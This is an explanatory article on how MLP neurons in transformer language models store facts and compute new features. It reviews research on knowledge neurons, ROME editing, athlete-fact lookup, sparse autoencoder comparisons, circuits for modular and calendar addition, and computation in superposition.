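Tokens that stopped being the top prediction had received a net contribution close to zero, so other tokens had mostly displaced them by rising in score. The last few layers were an exception, as some neurons there strongly lowered the top token's score. Even tokens that ended up as the top prediction received large negative contributions, so the outcome depended on the sum of positive and negative contributions.

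An experiment showed that values can affect the text a model generates. On prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, Geva and colleagues held the activations of ten GPT-2 neurons high, choosing neurons whose values favoured words such as "safe" and "thank". The share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, but the model's predictions became somewhat worse. Because the researchers kept the activations high whatever the text, the experiment doesn't show when those neurons would normally be active.

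A gated neuron with a negative activation does the opposite of what its value suggests, and suppresses the tokens that the value favours.

### From text patterns to stored facts

If MLP neurons are memory entries, some of them might store facts. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) proposed finding these neurons by gradually raising each neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adding up the effect on the probability of the correct answer. This method identified an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Suppressing them lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%. Suppressing neurons chosen by a simpler method lowered the probability by only 1.5%.

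These neurons affect the model's answer but rarely determine it. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same search to grammar in BERT, an older model that fills in missing words. They found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural "these" and "those", but suppressing such neurons changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. For facts, they cite tests in which edits to knowledge neurons worked between 2% and 48% of the time, depending on the model and the dataset. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, even though "scattered" can precede a singular noun, so the neuron seems to reflect which words occur together and not only grammatical number.

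Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a different idea of a key. Here the key is the whole vector of neuron activations in a layer, and the matrix W_out maps it to a value. A matrix can store many such pairs as a sum:

W = Σ_j v_j k_jᵀ

Multiplying W by the key k_i returns v_i scaled by ‖k_i‖², plus an unwanted contribution from every other value v_j, scaled by k_j · k_i. If the keys have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, retrieval is exact. Each fact can then involve every neuron in the layer, so no fact needs its own neuron.

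To make W return a new value v* for the key k*, ROME adds a single correction:

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) uᵀ, where u · k* = 1

It follows that W′k* = v*. ROME chooses u so that the correction disturbs the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

Niu and colleagues found that ROME edits took effect on 96–100% of the prompts they targeted but often failed to carry over to related ones. After an edit that changed Canada's capital from Ottawa to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still described Ottawa as the capital when the sentence began with Ottawa. Another edit changed the answer for people with a toothache to a lawyer, but the answer for people with "tooth pain" was still a dentist. They concluded that MLPs store patterns of token expression rather than knowledge.

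These failures count against the word "knowledge" more than against the memory account. A memory that maps Canada to Ottawa needs a separate entry to map Ottawa to Canada, so we would expect a one-way edit to fail in reverse. A more serious problem is that Hase and colleagues, whom Niu and colleagues cite, found discrepancies between where causal tests located a fact and how well edits worked. A successful edit may add a new association that outweighs the old one, so it is weak evidence of where the model had stored the fact.

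The part of this work that has held up best is its account of the order in which layers process a fact. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", its MLP layers add attributes such as "plays basketball" to the residual stream at the last token of the name. Later attention layers then move the attribute relevant to the question to the position where the model will answer. On this view, later layers use the MLP values directly, and the model produces its output only after that.

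### Looking up an athlete's sport

Recalling an athlete's sport is a good test of the memory account because the lookup depends on a conjunction of first name and surname. "Michael Jordan" and "Tim Duncan" should both give basketball, but "Michael Duncan" and "Tim Jordan" need not. Adding separate scores for the two names can't compute this conjunction, so the model needs a nonlinear step.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to reverse-engineer this step in Pythia 2.8B, an open language model, using about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. They found that they could remove most of the model. In what remains, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the surname's position, and MLP layers 2 to 6 turn the combined names into a sport that a linear readout can recover. This reduced model was 86% accurate on a filtered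 set of two-token names.

The team tested two explanations of what the five layers do. In the one-step explanation, each neuron detects several athletes at once, directly from their names. For example, a neuron might fire for "Michael or Tim" together with "Jordan or Duncan". It would sometimes fire for the wrong person, but other neurons would cover different groups of athletes, so the errors would average out. In the hashing explanation, the early layers first scramble each name into a code nearly perpendicular to every other name's code, and later layers map the codes to sports. Scrambling helps because the codes for "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" no longer share a large component.

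| Explanation | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One step | The five layers work independently | Cutting the paths between layers did significant damage, especially the paths from layer 2 |
| One step | The same neurons serve every fact about an athlete | Neurons' effects on nine facts about Michael Jordan were mostly uncorrelated |
| One step | Neurons that write the sport also compute the conjunction | Their own nonlinearity supplied about 23% of it in the median case |
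| Hashing | Early layers hold no readable information about sport | A linear probe was 50% accurate before the first of the five layers, against 33% by chance, and improved fairly steadily |
| Hashing | Early layers treat known and unknown names alike | Known names produced larger MLP outputs |
| Hashing | MLP layers break the additive structure of names | Outputs went 60–70% of the way, compared with 20–40% for random MLPs |

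For the 23% figure, the team used a measure called the non-linear excess. For a particular first name and surname, it is

E(both) − E(first name only) − E(surname only) + E(neither)

where E is the average activation over names of each kind. The result is 0 if the two names simply add and 1 for a perfect AND. Comparing the excess before and after a neuron's nonlinearity shows whether the neuron computed the conjunction itself or passed on one that earlier neurons had computed. The team made many subjective choices in this experiment, but the result fits with the damage from cutting the paths between layers. Both suggest that the lookup takes several steps.

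The results rule out pure hashing and the simple form of the one-step explanation. They don't rule out a mixture in which the early layers scramble the names while adding some information about the sport. The team found this weaker version of the hashing explanation very hard to disprove.

One neuron in layer 5 was a clear exception to the general lack of interpretable neurons. It responded more strongly to a baseball player than to another athlete in 89% of random pairs. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplified information about baseball that was already in the residual stream. But after the team removed the directions linked to that amplification from the neuron's key, it still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so it also seems to do some of the lookup. The neuron was not specific to baseball, though,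 since it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links".

Nanda and colleagues considered these results fairly negative because they had found what the five layers compute, but not how the neurons compute it. They suspect that there may be little more structure to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball barely helps to predict George Brett's sport, so the model has to memorise each athlete separately, and nothing in training favours a tidy way of doing so. They suggest treating these layers as a lookup table for names and studying how later layers use the results. However, 1,500 athletes are few compared with the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five layers, so a larger set of facts might reveal structure that this study could not detect.

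### Storing facts without meaningful keys

Later theoretical work shows how an MLP can store facts without neurons that correspond to them. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, start from a set of F example inputs x_i and the layer's outputs y_i. If h(x) is the vector of neuron activations and Σ̂ is the average of h(x_i)h(x_i)ᵀ over the examples, then

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σ_i y_i K(x_i, z), where K(x, z) = h(x)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ h(z)

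The layer's output for a new input z is thus a sum of its outputs for the examples, each weighted by a measure of that example's similarity to z. The keys here are whole examples instead of individual neurons. The formula holds because each y_i equals W_out h(x_i), so the sum becomes W_out Σ̂ Σ̂⁻¹ h(z), which is W_out h(z), the layer's ordinary output.

This identity holds for random MLPs as well as trained ones, as long as Σ̂ is invertible, which requires at least as many examples as neurons. We can therefore describe any such MLP as a memory of its inputs, so the description alone gives no information about what the MLP learned in training.

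Garcia and colleagues also built MLPs that store facts by design. These MLPs are gated layers without the SiLU. Both read directions of every neuron are random, and only the write directions depend on the facts. No neuron's key matches a meaningful pattern, yet the layer as a whole retrieves the right answers. This resembles the hashing explanation, with the random read directions scrambling the input. Garcia and colleagues argue that an MLP that stored each fact in its own neurons would hold too few facts to match real language models.

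A transformer can use a fact-storing MLP as a replaceable memory. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) replaced a small transformer's MLP with one that stored different facts, to check that the answers came from the MLP and not from the attention weights. For the swap to work, the transformer could have no residual connections, and its attention layers could pass information on only in a fixed form. Ordinary language models don't have these restrictions, and their MLPs do more than store facts.

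### Comparing raw neurons with sparse autoencoders

The memory account would still be useful if individual neurons were as easy to interpret as the features that other tools extract. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, compared them using SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. They also included transcoders, which are wide, sparsely active networks trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. For the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a gated model, the results included:

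| Units | Description score | Probing accuracy | Output variance explained | Uninterpretable units in a sample of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.78 | 0.85 | 70% | 35 |
| Transcoder | 0.79 | 0.85 | 64% | 23 |
| All raw neurons | 0.71 | 0.83 | 100% | 36 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.77 | 0.77 | 16% | 32 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.68 | 0.80 | 100% | not tested |

The description score measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activations on new text from its own description of when the unit fires. Raw neurons scored only slightly below sparse autoencoders. The neurons did better on a redundancy test because they rarely split a simple concept across several units. Sparse autoencoders were better at separating correlated concepts such as gender and profession, although Ye and colleagues found that test unstable.

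The comparison is less favourable to raw neurons than the paper's title implies. Neurons with random weights scored 0.68 on descriptions and trained neurons scored 0.71, so this test barely distinguishes trained neurons from random ones. Keeping only the ten most active neurons raised the score to 0.77, but those ten explain just 16% of the variance in the layer's output, so an explanation based on them would leave out most of what the layer writes.

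For the last column, one of the researchers judged the units without knowing their source and found no clear pattern in 36 of the 50 raw neurons, whereas Geva and colleagues' students had found one in every key. The models and standards both differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to either. Sparse autoencoders did no better than raw neurons, so the two are "nearly as interpretable" partly because most units of both kinds were hard to interpret. Transcoders produced a larger number of interpretable features, but most of the extra ones responded to superficial patterns such as a particular word.

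Tools with similar scores can also find different features. Only 527 of the layer's 9,216 neurons had a write direction that closely matched a transcoder feature's, with a cosine above 0.9. Two thirds of the 16,384 transcoder features had no neuron with a cosine above 0.3. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated the neurons' mixed responses into simpler features or produced features that the model doesn't use.

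### Where the memory account works and where it fails

The account works best for late neurons that complete common phrases, such as the one that promotes "part". Their keys respond to recognisable text, and their values affect the output almost directly.

Most neurons in the models that Oh and colleagues traced act through later layers, so the output matrix is the wrong tool for interpreting their values. A later neuron with read direction r receives m(r · v) from an earlier neuron with activation m and value v. This contribution depends on how well v aligns with r, not on which tokens v favours. In the athlete study, for instance, the relevant question was whether a later attention layer could read the sport from the residual stream.

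The account also explains little about which features a key combines. A list of activating texts can suggest that a neuron responds to "Michael Jordan", but not whether it combines separate features for the two names or responds to a single "Michael Jordan" feature built by earlier layers. *MemoryLLM* (2026), which proposes memory layers that work without context, makes the related criticism that the inputs to ordinary MLP keys already include information from context, so guessing what a key represents takes extensive searching through data.

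Finally, retrieval is a poor description of a weighted sum, because the output depends on how active each entry is as well as which entries are active. If two neurons write v and −v with activations of 5 and 4.8, both entries are strongly active, but together they add only 0.2v to the residual stream.

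## How MLP neurons add numbers

Addition follows a rule, so a network can learn a method that also works for sums it has never seen, whereas it has to memorise each athlete's sport separately. Researchers also know the formula for the right answer, so they know what to look for in the weights. Partly for these reasons, they have traced the step from old features to new ones further in arithmetic than anywhere else.

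### Addition on a circle

The first detailed account came from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, they trained a small one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. This means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on 30% of the possible pairs. It first memorised these pairs and only much later began to get the others right, a delayed jump in accuracy called grokking.

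The trained network places each number a on a circle at the angle wa and stores it as cos(wa) and sin(wa). Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, which the network can do with two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The rest is linear. The score for each possible answer c is

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

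For a given c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers, so the output weights can compute the score for c as a weighted sum. It reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. On any one circle, some wrong answers score almost as well, so the network uses five circles with different values of w and adds up their scores.

Only the products, such as cos(wa) cos(wb), need a nonlinearity. A ReLU neuron can supply them because ReLU(z) = (z + |z|)/2. The z part is linear, so it can't produce products, but |z| rises on both sides of zero, roughly as z² does. If z = cos(wa) + cos(wb), then z² contains the term 2 cos(wa) cos(wb). It also contains unwanted terms, which other neurons have to cancel.

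Nanda and colleagues found that 433 of the 512 neurons behaved much like this. For each one, a degree-two polynomial in the sines and cosines of a single circle explained over 85% of the variance in its activation. Replacing the 433 activations with these polynomials raised the loss by only 3%. Keeping only the parts of the MLP's activations that matched cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) lowered the loss by 77%, so the other terms were slightly harmful byproducts. Two of the four attention heads computed similar polynomials, so the MLP was not the only source of products.

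### How ReLU neurons double an angle

This analysis described the MLP's inputs and outputs, but not how the neurons' weights turned the inputs into the outputs. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out that step for networks that add modulo 59. They restricted the attention to averaging the two numbers' vectors, so the MLP had to do all the multiplication.

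The average of two points on a circle lies in the direction halfway between them, at the angle s = w(a + b)/2. The MLP therefore has to double this angle. Each neuron has a preferred angle φ. Its activation is proportional to ReLU(cos(s − φ)), so it fires most strongly when s equals φ, and it writes in the direction 2φ. Suppose a network has eight such neurons, spaced 45 degrees apart, and s is 30 degrees. Four of them fire:

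| Preferred angle φ | Activation | Write direction 2φ |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.87 | 0° |
| 45° | 0.97 | 90° |
| 90° | 0.50 | 180° |
| 315° | 0.26 | 270° |

The contributions at 0° and 180° leave 0.37 along the first axis, and those at 90° and 270° leave 0.71 along the second. Together they point at 62.6 degrees, close to the correct 60, although no single neuron wrote in that direction. With more neurons, the sum approaches an integral over all preferred angles:

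∫ ReLU(cos(s − φ)) (cos 2φ, sin 2φ) dφ = (2/3) (cos 2s, sin 2s)

Yip and colleagues describe the MLP as doing numerical integration, with each neuron contributing one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. In their main network, the neurons' write angles were almost exactly twice their read angles, and the rectangles' sum differed from the true integral by 3–5%. They also used the weights to prove limits on the error without running the network on every input, but these limits were much looser, at 48–70%. They attribute the gap between the proven limits and the measured error to an incomplete understanding of how the rectangles' errors cancel.

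This method doesn't work on its own when the two numbers lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their average is zero and has no direction to double. The networks compensated with weaker signals at twice each neuron's main frequency, which are strongest in these cases. The same pattern appeared in most of the 151 networks the team trained. In 100 of them, every neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, and in 78 of those, the angles also approximately doubled on every circle.

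Even for this task, changing the training settings produced different circuits, according to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, a 2025 paper that reviews this work. Researchers call the circuit that multiplies its inputs the "clock" and the one that doubles an average the "pizza".

### Comparing years in GPT-2

A language model learns arithmetic as one skill among many, so its neurons may be less tidy than those of a network trained only on arithmetic. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) prompted the smallest GPT-2 model with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The next two digits should be above 32, and the model gave valid years 82 percentage points more probability than invalid ones.

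To find the components responsible, the researchers set the start year to 01 along one path at a time through the model and measured how the prediction changed. Attention heads carried the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last few MLP layers made the comparison.

No single neuron could produce the correct scores for every start year, because the scores depend on the start year and a neuron's activation only scales its fixed write direction. Several neurons together can. Suppose one neuron fires for start years from 30 onwards and lowers the scores of end years up to 30, and another does the same with 60. A start year of 45 triggers only the first neuron, and a start year of 75 triggers both. With more neurons, the cut-off follows the start year more closely. Hanna and colleagues added up the effects of the ten most important of the 3,072 neurons in one GPT-2 layer and found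 that they produced a rough greater-than, which became sharper when more neurons were included.

They also found that the vectors entering these layers were arranged in order of start year. But removing the dimensions showing this order barely affected the predictions, so an orderly arrangement is weak evidence that a model computes with it. When the end year came first and the start year had to be predicted, GPT-2 used the same components and wrongly predicted a later year, so the circuit didn't reflect a general understanding of order.

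### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models solve arithmetic with many such partial rules. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in four models. In Llama3-8B, they found that keeping about 200 neurons in each middle and late MLP layer, or 1.5% of the total, was enough for most of the arithmetic.

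They then plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron fired for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180. Others responded to a number in a certain range, a result with a certain remainder when divided by a fixed number, or two equal numbers. Each heuristic favours many answers, but few answers fit several heuristics at once. For 226 − 68, a neuron that favours results from 150 to 180 and one that favours results ending in 8 would leave 158, 168 and 178. A third that favours results below 165 would leave only 158.

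This method labelled 91% of the most important neurons with at least one heuristic. Switching off every neuron with a given label reduced accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on problems that heuristic applied to, and by less on other problems. The remaining heuristics kept many answers correct. Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right, but these neurons contributed slightly less in total to the correct answer.

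The 91% figure is less impressive than it seems because Nikankin and colleagues drew up the list of heuristics after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron if its strongest activations overlapped with a heuristic by more than 60%. They acknowledge that the categories reflect patterns people can recognise, which may differ from those the model uses.

If these neurons do general arithmetic, they should work when the notation changes. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) wrote the same calculations as symbols, Python code and word problems, and ranked the neurons separately for each. The rankings agreed most on the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer. In Llama-3-8B, removing the shared neurons quickly damaged performance in all three, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

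Naganna and colleagues also looked at calculations that the model got right in one notation and wrong in another. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the correct run into the failed one fixed over 97% of the additions and subtractions. They conclude that the notations share a circuit and that failures come from the activations in that circuit. The first conclusion is better supported than the second. Neurons in these late layers may already carry the answer, in which case copying their activations would just copy the answer, without showing what went wrong in the failed run.

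The shared neurons' roles also varied more across notations than their importance did. On average, only 31% received the same heuristic label in all three notations, though 54% did for addition, and partial agreement was common.

### Numbers on a helix

Other work looked in language models for the circles found in small networks. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent numbers along a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. A number's angle on the period-10 circle repeats every ten numbers, so it gives the last digit, and its angle on the period-2 circle shows whether the number is even.

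To test whether the models use this structure, the researchers replaced a number's activations with the closest point on a helix fitted to them. In GPT-J, a model without gated neurons, this raised the correct sum's score by 7.2, nearly as much as the true activations did (8.3). A polynomial fit of the same size raised it by 3.1. The helix did less well on several other tasks, including integer division, where a generic fit of the same size worked better.

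Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the clock method. Attention heads bring the helices for a and b to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and later layers convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. This account identifies the inputs and output of the composition step, but the role of individual neurons in it was still mostly unclear.

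### Finding the layer where Llama adds

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) traced this step to individual neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, which has gated MLPs. They tested the model on sums of numbers up to 100, questions such as "what month is six months after August?", and similar questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock. Months repeat every 12, so the model could have added on a 12-month circle, as the small networks did on their own circles.

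The team first had to find where the addition takes place. They used distributed alignment search, which is trained to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries one piece of information, such as the starting month. To test the directions, they swap the stream's content along them between two prompts. If the directions carry the starting month, moving that content from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should make the model answer December.

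At the last token, just before the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting point or the number to add worked in 93–99% of cases on the three calendar and clock tasks. Just after this MLP, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, but swapping the result now worked. So the MLP takes in the two inputs separately and outputs their sum. The evidence is weaker for plain addition, where swapping one number worked only 62–64% of the time even before the MLP. The model may already have begun to combine the two numbers by then.

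The result is an ordinary sum, even when the question is about months. Moving the result for "six months after August" into a plain addition prompt tended to make the model answer 14, since August is month 8, and it never named a month. Moving the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months produced February. The model also kept sums of 9 and 21 separate at this point, though both mean September. It converts sums into months only in later layers, where many of its mistakes seem to arise. When the model had answered a month question wrongly, moving its result into an addition prompt still gave the correct sum 63% of the time, such as 30 for twenty months after October.

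### Twenty-eight neurons

To find the neurons that write the sum, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each write direction w_j lies within the directions that carry the result. If the columns of R are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions, the score is

‖Rᵀ w_j‖ / ‖w_j‖

The score is 1 if the neuron writes only to these directions and 0 if it writes to none of them. Addition uses 16 directions in a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so a random vector would score about 0.06. The team chose a cut-off of 0.4 by eye, and 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, passed. The same cut-off selected 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these neurons were among the 28 for addition.

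They then tested the 28 neurons by setting activations in layer 18 to zero:

| Task | Normal accuracy | Without the 28 | With only the 28 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 24% | 86% | 0.5% |
| Hours | 93% | 51% | 81% | 4% |
| Months | 81% | 37% | 78% | 8% |
| Weekdays | 92% | 41% | 90% | 14% |

For the calendar and clock tasks, the table covers only additions of up to one full cycle. Accuracy was lower for longer additions, but removing the 28 neurons reduced it by a similar amount. Removing them also lowered accuracy when the team reworded the questions.

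These results are strong for such a small group, but the "only the 28" test removed only the other neurons in layer 18. It kept every other layer, including those that supply the two numbers and those that produce the answer, so it doesn't show that the 28 neurons can add by themselves. The 24% that remains without the 28 neurons is far above chance, so the model must have some other way to reach many sums.

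The 28 neurons fall into six clusters, whose activations rise and fall as the sum increases, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron writes to the circle that has the same period as its activations. The clusters write in nearly perpendicular directions, so each can update its circle without disturbing the others. None of the periods is 12, 7 or 24, which is further evidence that the model adds months, days and hours as ordinary numbers.

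### Adding 18 and 4

Gated neurons suit this task because, when the gate is open, a neuron roughly multiplies its two readings. If the gate reads cos(wa) and the up direction reads cos(wb), the neuron supplies the first product in the formula for cos(w(a + b)), which is cos(wa)cos(wb). Feucht and colleagues use the term "split neurons" for neurons whose gate reads one number and whose up direction reads the other. In one neuron with period 5, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the up value responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of five.

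One neuron isn't enough for a full product, because the gate closes when cos(wa) is negative. A second neuron with both readings reversed supplies the missing half, since

SiLU(g)u + SiLU(−g)(−u) = gu

holds exactly. The sine and cosine of the sum need four products in all, so this construction would take eight neurons per circle. Llama has six in its period-5 cluster, so it can't be using this exact arrangement, and their combined output points only roughly in the right direction.

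By the team's criterion, 17 of the 28 neurons were split on the hours task. The rest were mixed, meaning their gate and up directions didn't divide the two inputs as clearly. In plain addition, all 28 were mixed. A mixed neuron can still supply products. For example, if both readings contain cos(wa) + cos(wb), multiplying them gives 2 cos(wa) cos(wb) along with terms that other neurons must cancel.

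For "four hours after 18:00", the arithmetic on two of the circles is:

| Period | Angle of 18 | Angle of 4 | Angle of the sum | Sums that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 216° | 288° | 504°, which is 144° | 2, 7, 12, 17, 22, 27, … |
| 20 | 324° | 72° | 396°, which is 36° | 2, 22, 42, 62, … |

On the period-5 circle, one step is 72 degrees. The number 18 has a cosine of −0.81 and a sine of −0.59, and 4 has a cosine of 0.31 and a sine of −0.95. The products give

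cosine of the sum: (−0.81)(0.31) − (−0.59)(−0.95) = −0.81

sine of the sum: (−0.59)(0.31) + (−0.81)(−0.95) = 0.59

These are the cosine and sine of 144 degrees, or two steps, and 22 is indeed two more than a multiple of five.

Every sum that fits the period-20 circle also fits the period-5 one, so the smaller circle may seem redundant. Its value is in separating neighbouring answers. If later layers score each candidate by how closely its angle matches, as the small networks do, the scores are:

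| Candidate | Period 5 | Period 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 23 | 0.31 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 27 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

The period-20 circle alone barely separates 22 from 23, and the period-5 circle alone can't separate 22 from 27. An experiment on the smallest circle supports this explanation. Two of the 28 neurons have a period of 2, and they write in opposite ways for odd and even sums. Switching off only these two moved probability from the correct answer to its neighbours, which have the opposite parity.

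The table also shows that the account is incomplete, because 2 scores as highly as 22. In the real model, the clusters with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 all pointed in about the right directions for this question, but those with periods 50 and 100 were barely active. The first four periods all divide 20, so those clusters can't distinguish 22 from 2 or 42, and the model must get the rough size of the sum from somewhere else. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their cut-off excluded some neurons with long periods. When only the 28 neurons were kept in the layer, most of the additional errors came when both numbers were large.

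### Heuristics and circles compared

The heuristic account, which describes a collection of unrelated rules, and the trigonometric account, which describes a single method, can both fit the behaviour of the same neuron. A neuron that responds to multiples of five meets the definition of a remainder heuristic. A neuron with a period of 100 is positive over a stretch of about 50 numbers, so its strongest activations could look like a range heuristic. Requiring an overlap of only 60% is too loose a standard to distinguish a smooth wave from a rule with sharp edges.

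The accounts differ more over how the neurons work together. In a bag of heuristics, each neuron independently promotes certain answers. In the clock method, each neuron's output also contains unwanted terms, and the answer appears only when the outputs of the whole cluster are added together. The evidence from layer 18 favours the clock method for that layer, because a set of separate rules doesn't explain why neurons write to the circle whose period they respond to.

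But the heuristic account is still needed, because it covers three more operations, many more layers and patterns that aren't periodic, such as two equal numbers. Nikankin and colleagues call the Fourier view, which describes numbers by such periods, partial. It's plausible that both accounts hold, with clusters in the middle layers building the sum and heuristic neurons in later layers turning it into an answer. For example, the neuron in layer 24 of Llama3-8B that favours results from 150 to 180 could be responding to a sum that earlier layers have already placed on the circles. This would fit the division of labour that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose for GPT-J. One test would be to remove the layer-18 clusters and check whether the later neurons stop responding to the right results.

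Steering experiments also suggest that the circles are only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues used directions learned from plain addition to move the sum to a different position on each circle. On average, this shifted the answers as predicted, including answers about months and hours, but the researchers had to make the new signal ten times as strong as the original. Even then, the steering largely failed on some prompts.

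### How far the result extends

The 28 neurons come from one layer of one model, and Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may not use the same mechanism. They did not test questions that require counting backwards or finding the time between two dates. Llama also encodes each number up to 999 as a single token, so the results may not carry over to models that split numbers into digits.

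Weekdays were a partial exception even within this model. The neurons mattered for them, but the swaps made sense only if Monday counted as 5 instead of 1, and the steering worked best when Saturday counted as 0. The team could not explain how the model numbers the days.

The method also depended on knowing which features to look for, as work on modular multiplication shows. Earlier analyses found that networks trained on this task used nearly every frequency, which suggested that their method was harder to interpret than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to how those analyses arranged the numbers. When the modulus is prime, every number except 0 is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying means adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. Arranging the numbers by exponent showed that the neurons form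 clear clusters by frequency, as they do for addition. Most features in a language model have no known formula of this kind, so researchers can't tell in advance which arrangement would make the neurons' computation interpretable.

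## Computing more features than there are neurons

A model that used a separate neuron for each new feature would soon run out of neurons. A thousand features form 499,500 pairs, while an MLP layer in the smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 neurons. Most of those pairs don't matter, but a model that stores many names, phrases and facts probably needs more conjunctions than it has neurons.

Computation in superposition is a possible way around this limit. The layer computes more new features than it has neurons by letting features share neurons, which relies on only a few features being active at once. This is harder than storing features in superposition, where interference depends only on how much the features' directions overlap. As *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains, the neurons' nonlinearity adds much more interference during computation, in ways that researchers don't fully understand.

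### Absolute values with shared neurons

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to output the absolute value |x| of every input feature. Each feature was usually zero and otherwise lay between −1 and 1. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), an exact circuit needs two neurons per feature. One set of networks had 100 features but only 40 neurons, enough to compute 20 features exactly. The training objective weighted some features more heavily than others.

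When the features were nonzero most of the time, each neuron responded to a single feature, so at least 60 features had no neuron. As features became rarer, some neurons responded to several of the less important ones. When each feature was nonzero one time in a thousand, every neuron responded to many features.

The networks limited interference by making it lopsided. Suppose a neuron reads feature 1 with a weight of 2 and feature 2 with a weight of −1/2, and writes to their outputs with weights of 1/2 and 2. If feature 2 is −1 and feature 1 is 0, the activation is 1/2. The neuron adds the correct value of 1 to output 2 and a stray 1/4 to output 1. If feature 1 is 1 and feature 2 is 0, the activation is 2. The neuron adds the correct 1 to output 1, but also adds 4 to output 2, which should be zero. A second neuron also fires and pushes output 2 below zero, and a ReLU on the output replaces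 the negative value with zero.

This can go wrong when both features are on, because the second neuron may also erase the true value of feature 2. That matters little if the features are rare. The trick also depends on the final ReLU, which Shi and colleagues describe as removing the negative contribution. An MLP layer in a transformer has no ReLU on its output, so neurons in a later layer would have to remove it.

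### Every pair from random groups

Hänni and colleagues asked how many neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair among m features when at most s of the features are on at once. They call this task universal AND. A linear readout must give the value of every AND to within ε on every allowed input.

The solution assigns each neuron a random group of features, including each feature with probability p. The neuron takes every feature in its group as input with a weight of 1, and a bias of −1 makes it fire only if at least two of them are on. To determine whether features a and b are both on, the readout averages the activations of all the neurons that have both in their groups.

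Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 neurons, and p is 0.05. Each neuron then reads about 50 features, and each pair of features shares about 10,000 × 0.05² = 25 neurons. If four features are on, the average readings for the pair a and b are:

| Features that are on | Average reading for "a AND b" | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and two others | 1.10 | 1 |
| a and three others | 0.15 | 0 |
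| Four others | 0.01 | 0 |

In the first row, a and b together contribute 1 after the bias, and each of the two other features adds 0.05 on average because it belongs to one in twenty of the groups. In the second row, a cancels the bias, so each of the three other features again adds 0.05 on average. In the third row, a neuron fires only if its group contains at least two of the four other features, which is rare. Averaging over 25 neurons keeps most readings within about 0.1 of these values, although some pairs by chance share far fewer than 25 neurons. The layer computes about 50 times as many ANDs as it has neurons.

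The errors stay small only while few features are on. With 20 features on, the average reading when a is on and b is off rises to 19 × 0.05 = 0.95, which is almost the value that should mean both are on.

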